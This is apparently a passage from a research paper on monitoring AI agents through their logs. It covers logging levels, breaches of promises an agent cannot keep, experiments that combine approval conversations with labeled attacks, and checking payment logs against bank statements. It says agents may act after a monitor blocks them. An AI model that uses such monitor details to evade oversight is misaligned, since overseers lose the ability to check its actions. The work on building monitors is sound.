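| ONCE | A receipt from the system that received the report | Fulfilment |
| EACH | Every request and answer, with a number that links them, and a record of the agent's setup | A breach, but only if the setup rules out an answer |
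| EACH-24 | Every request and answer, with a number that links them, times from one clock, and regular entries while the agent is silent | A breach |

None of the twelve fields records the agent's setup, such as which tools it has and whether it can run without a new message. An operator could record the setup at the start of each session and after every change. A monitor could then refute an impossible promise on the day the agent makes it.

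The same study suggests combining τ-bench's conversations, in which users approve actions, with AgentDojo's labeled attacks, which could show how much better logs would help. If the five rules then raised far fewer false alarms and still caught most attacks, the missing approvals would have been the main problem; otherwise, the rules themselves would be too crude. The experiment would also need live agents, because replaying logs can't show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it.

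An operator could estimate how many entries are missing or wrong by comparing a month of the agent's payment log with the bank's statement. Every payment that appears in only one of them is an error, and the number of errors gives a rough value for the *l* in the theorem about altered entries. The operator would also need to compare the approvals with the managers' own records. For reminders, researchers could leave the scheduler running until the promised time and see whether the reminder arrives on the right day.
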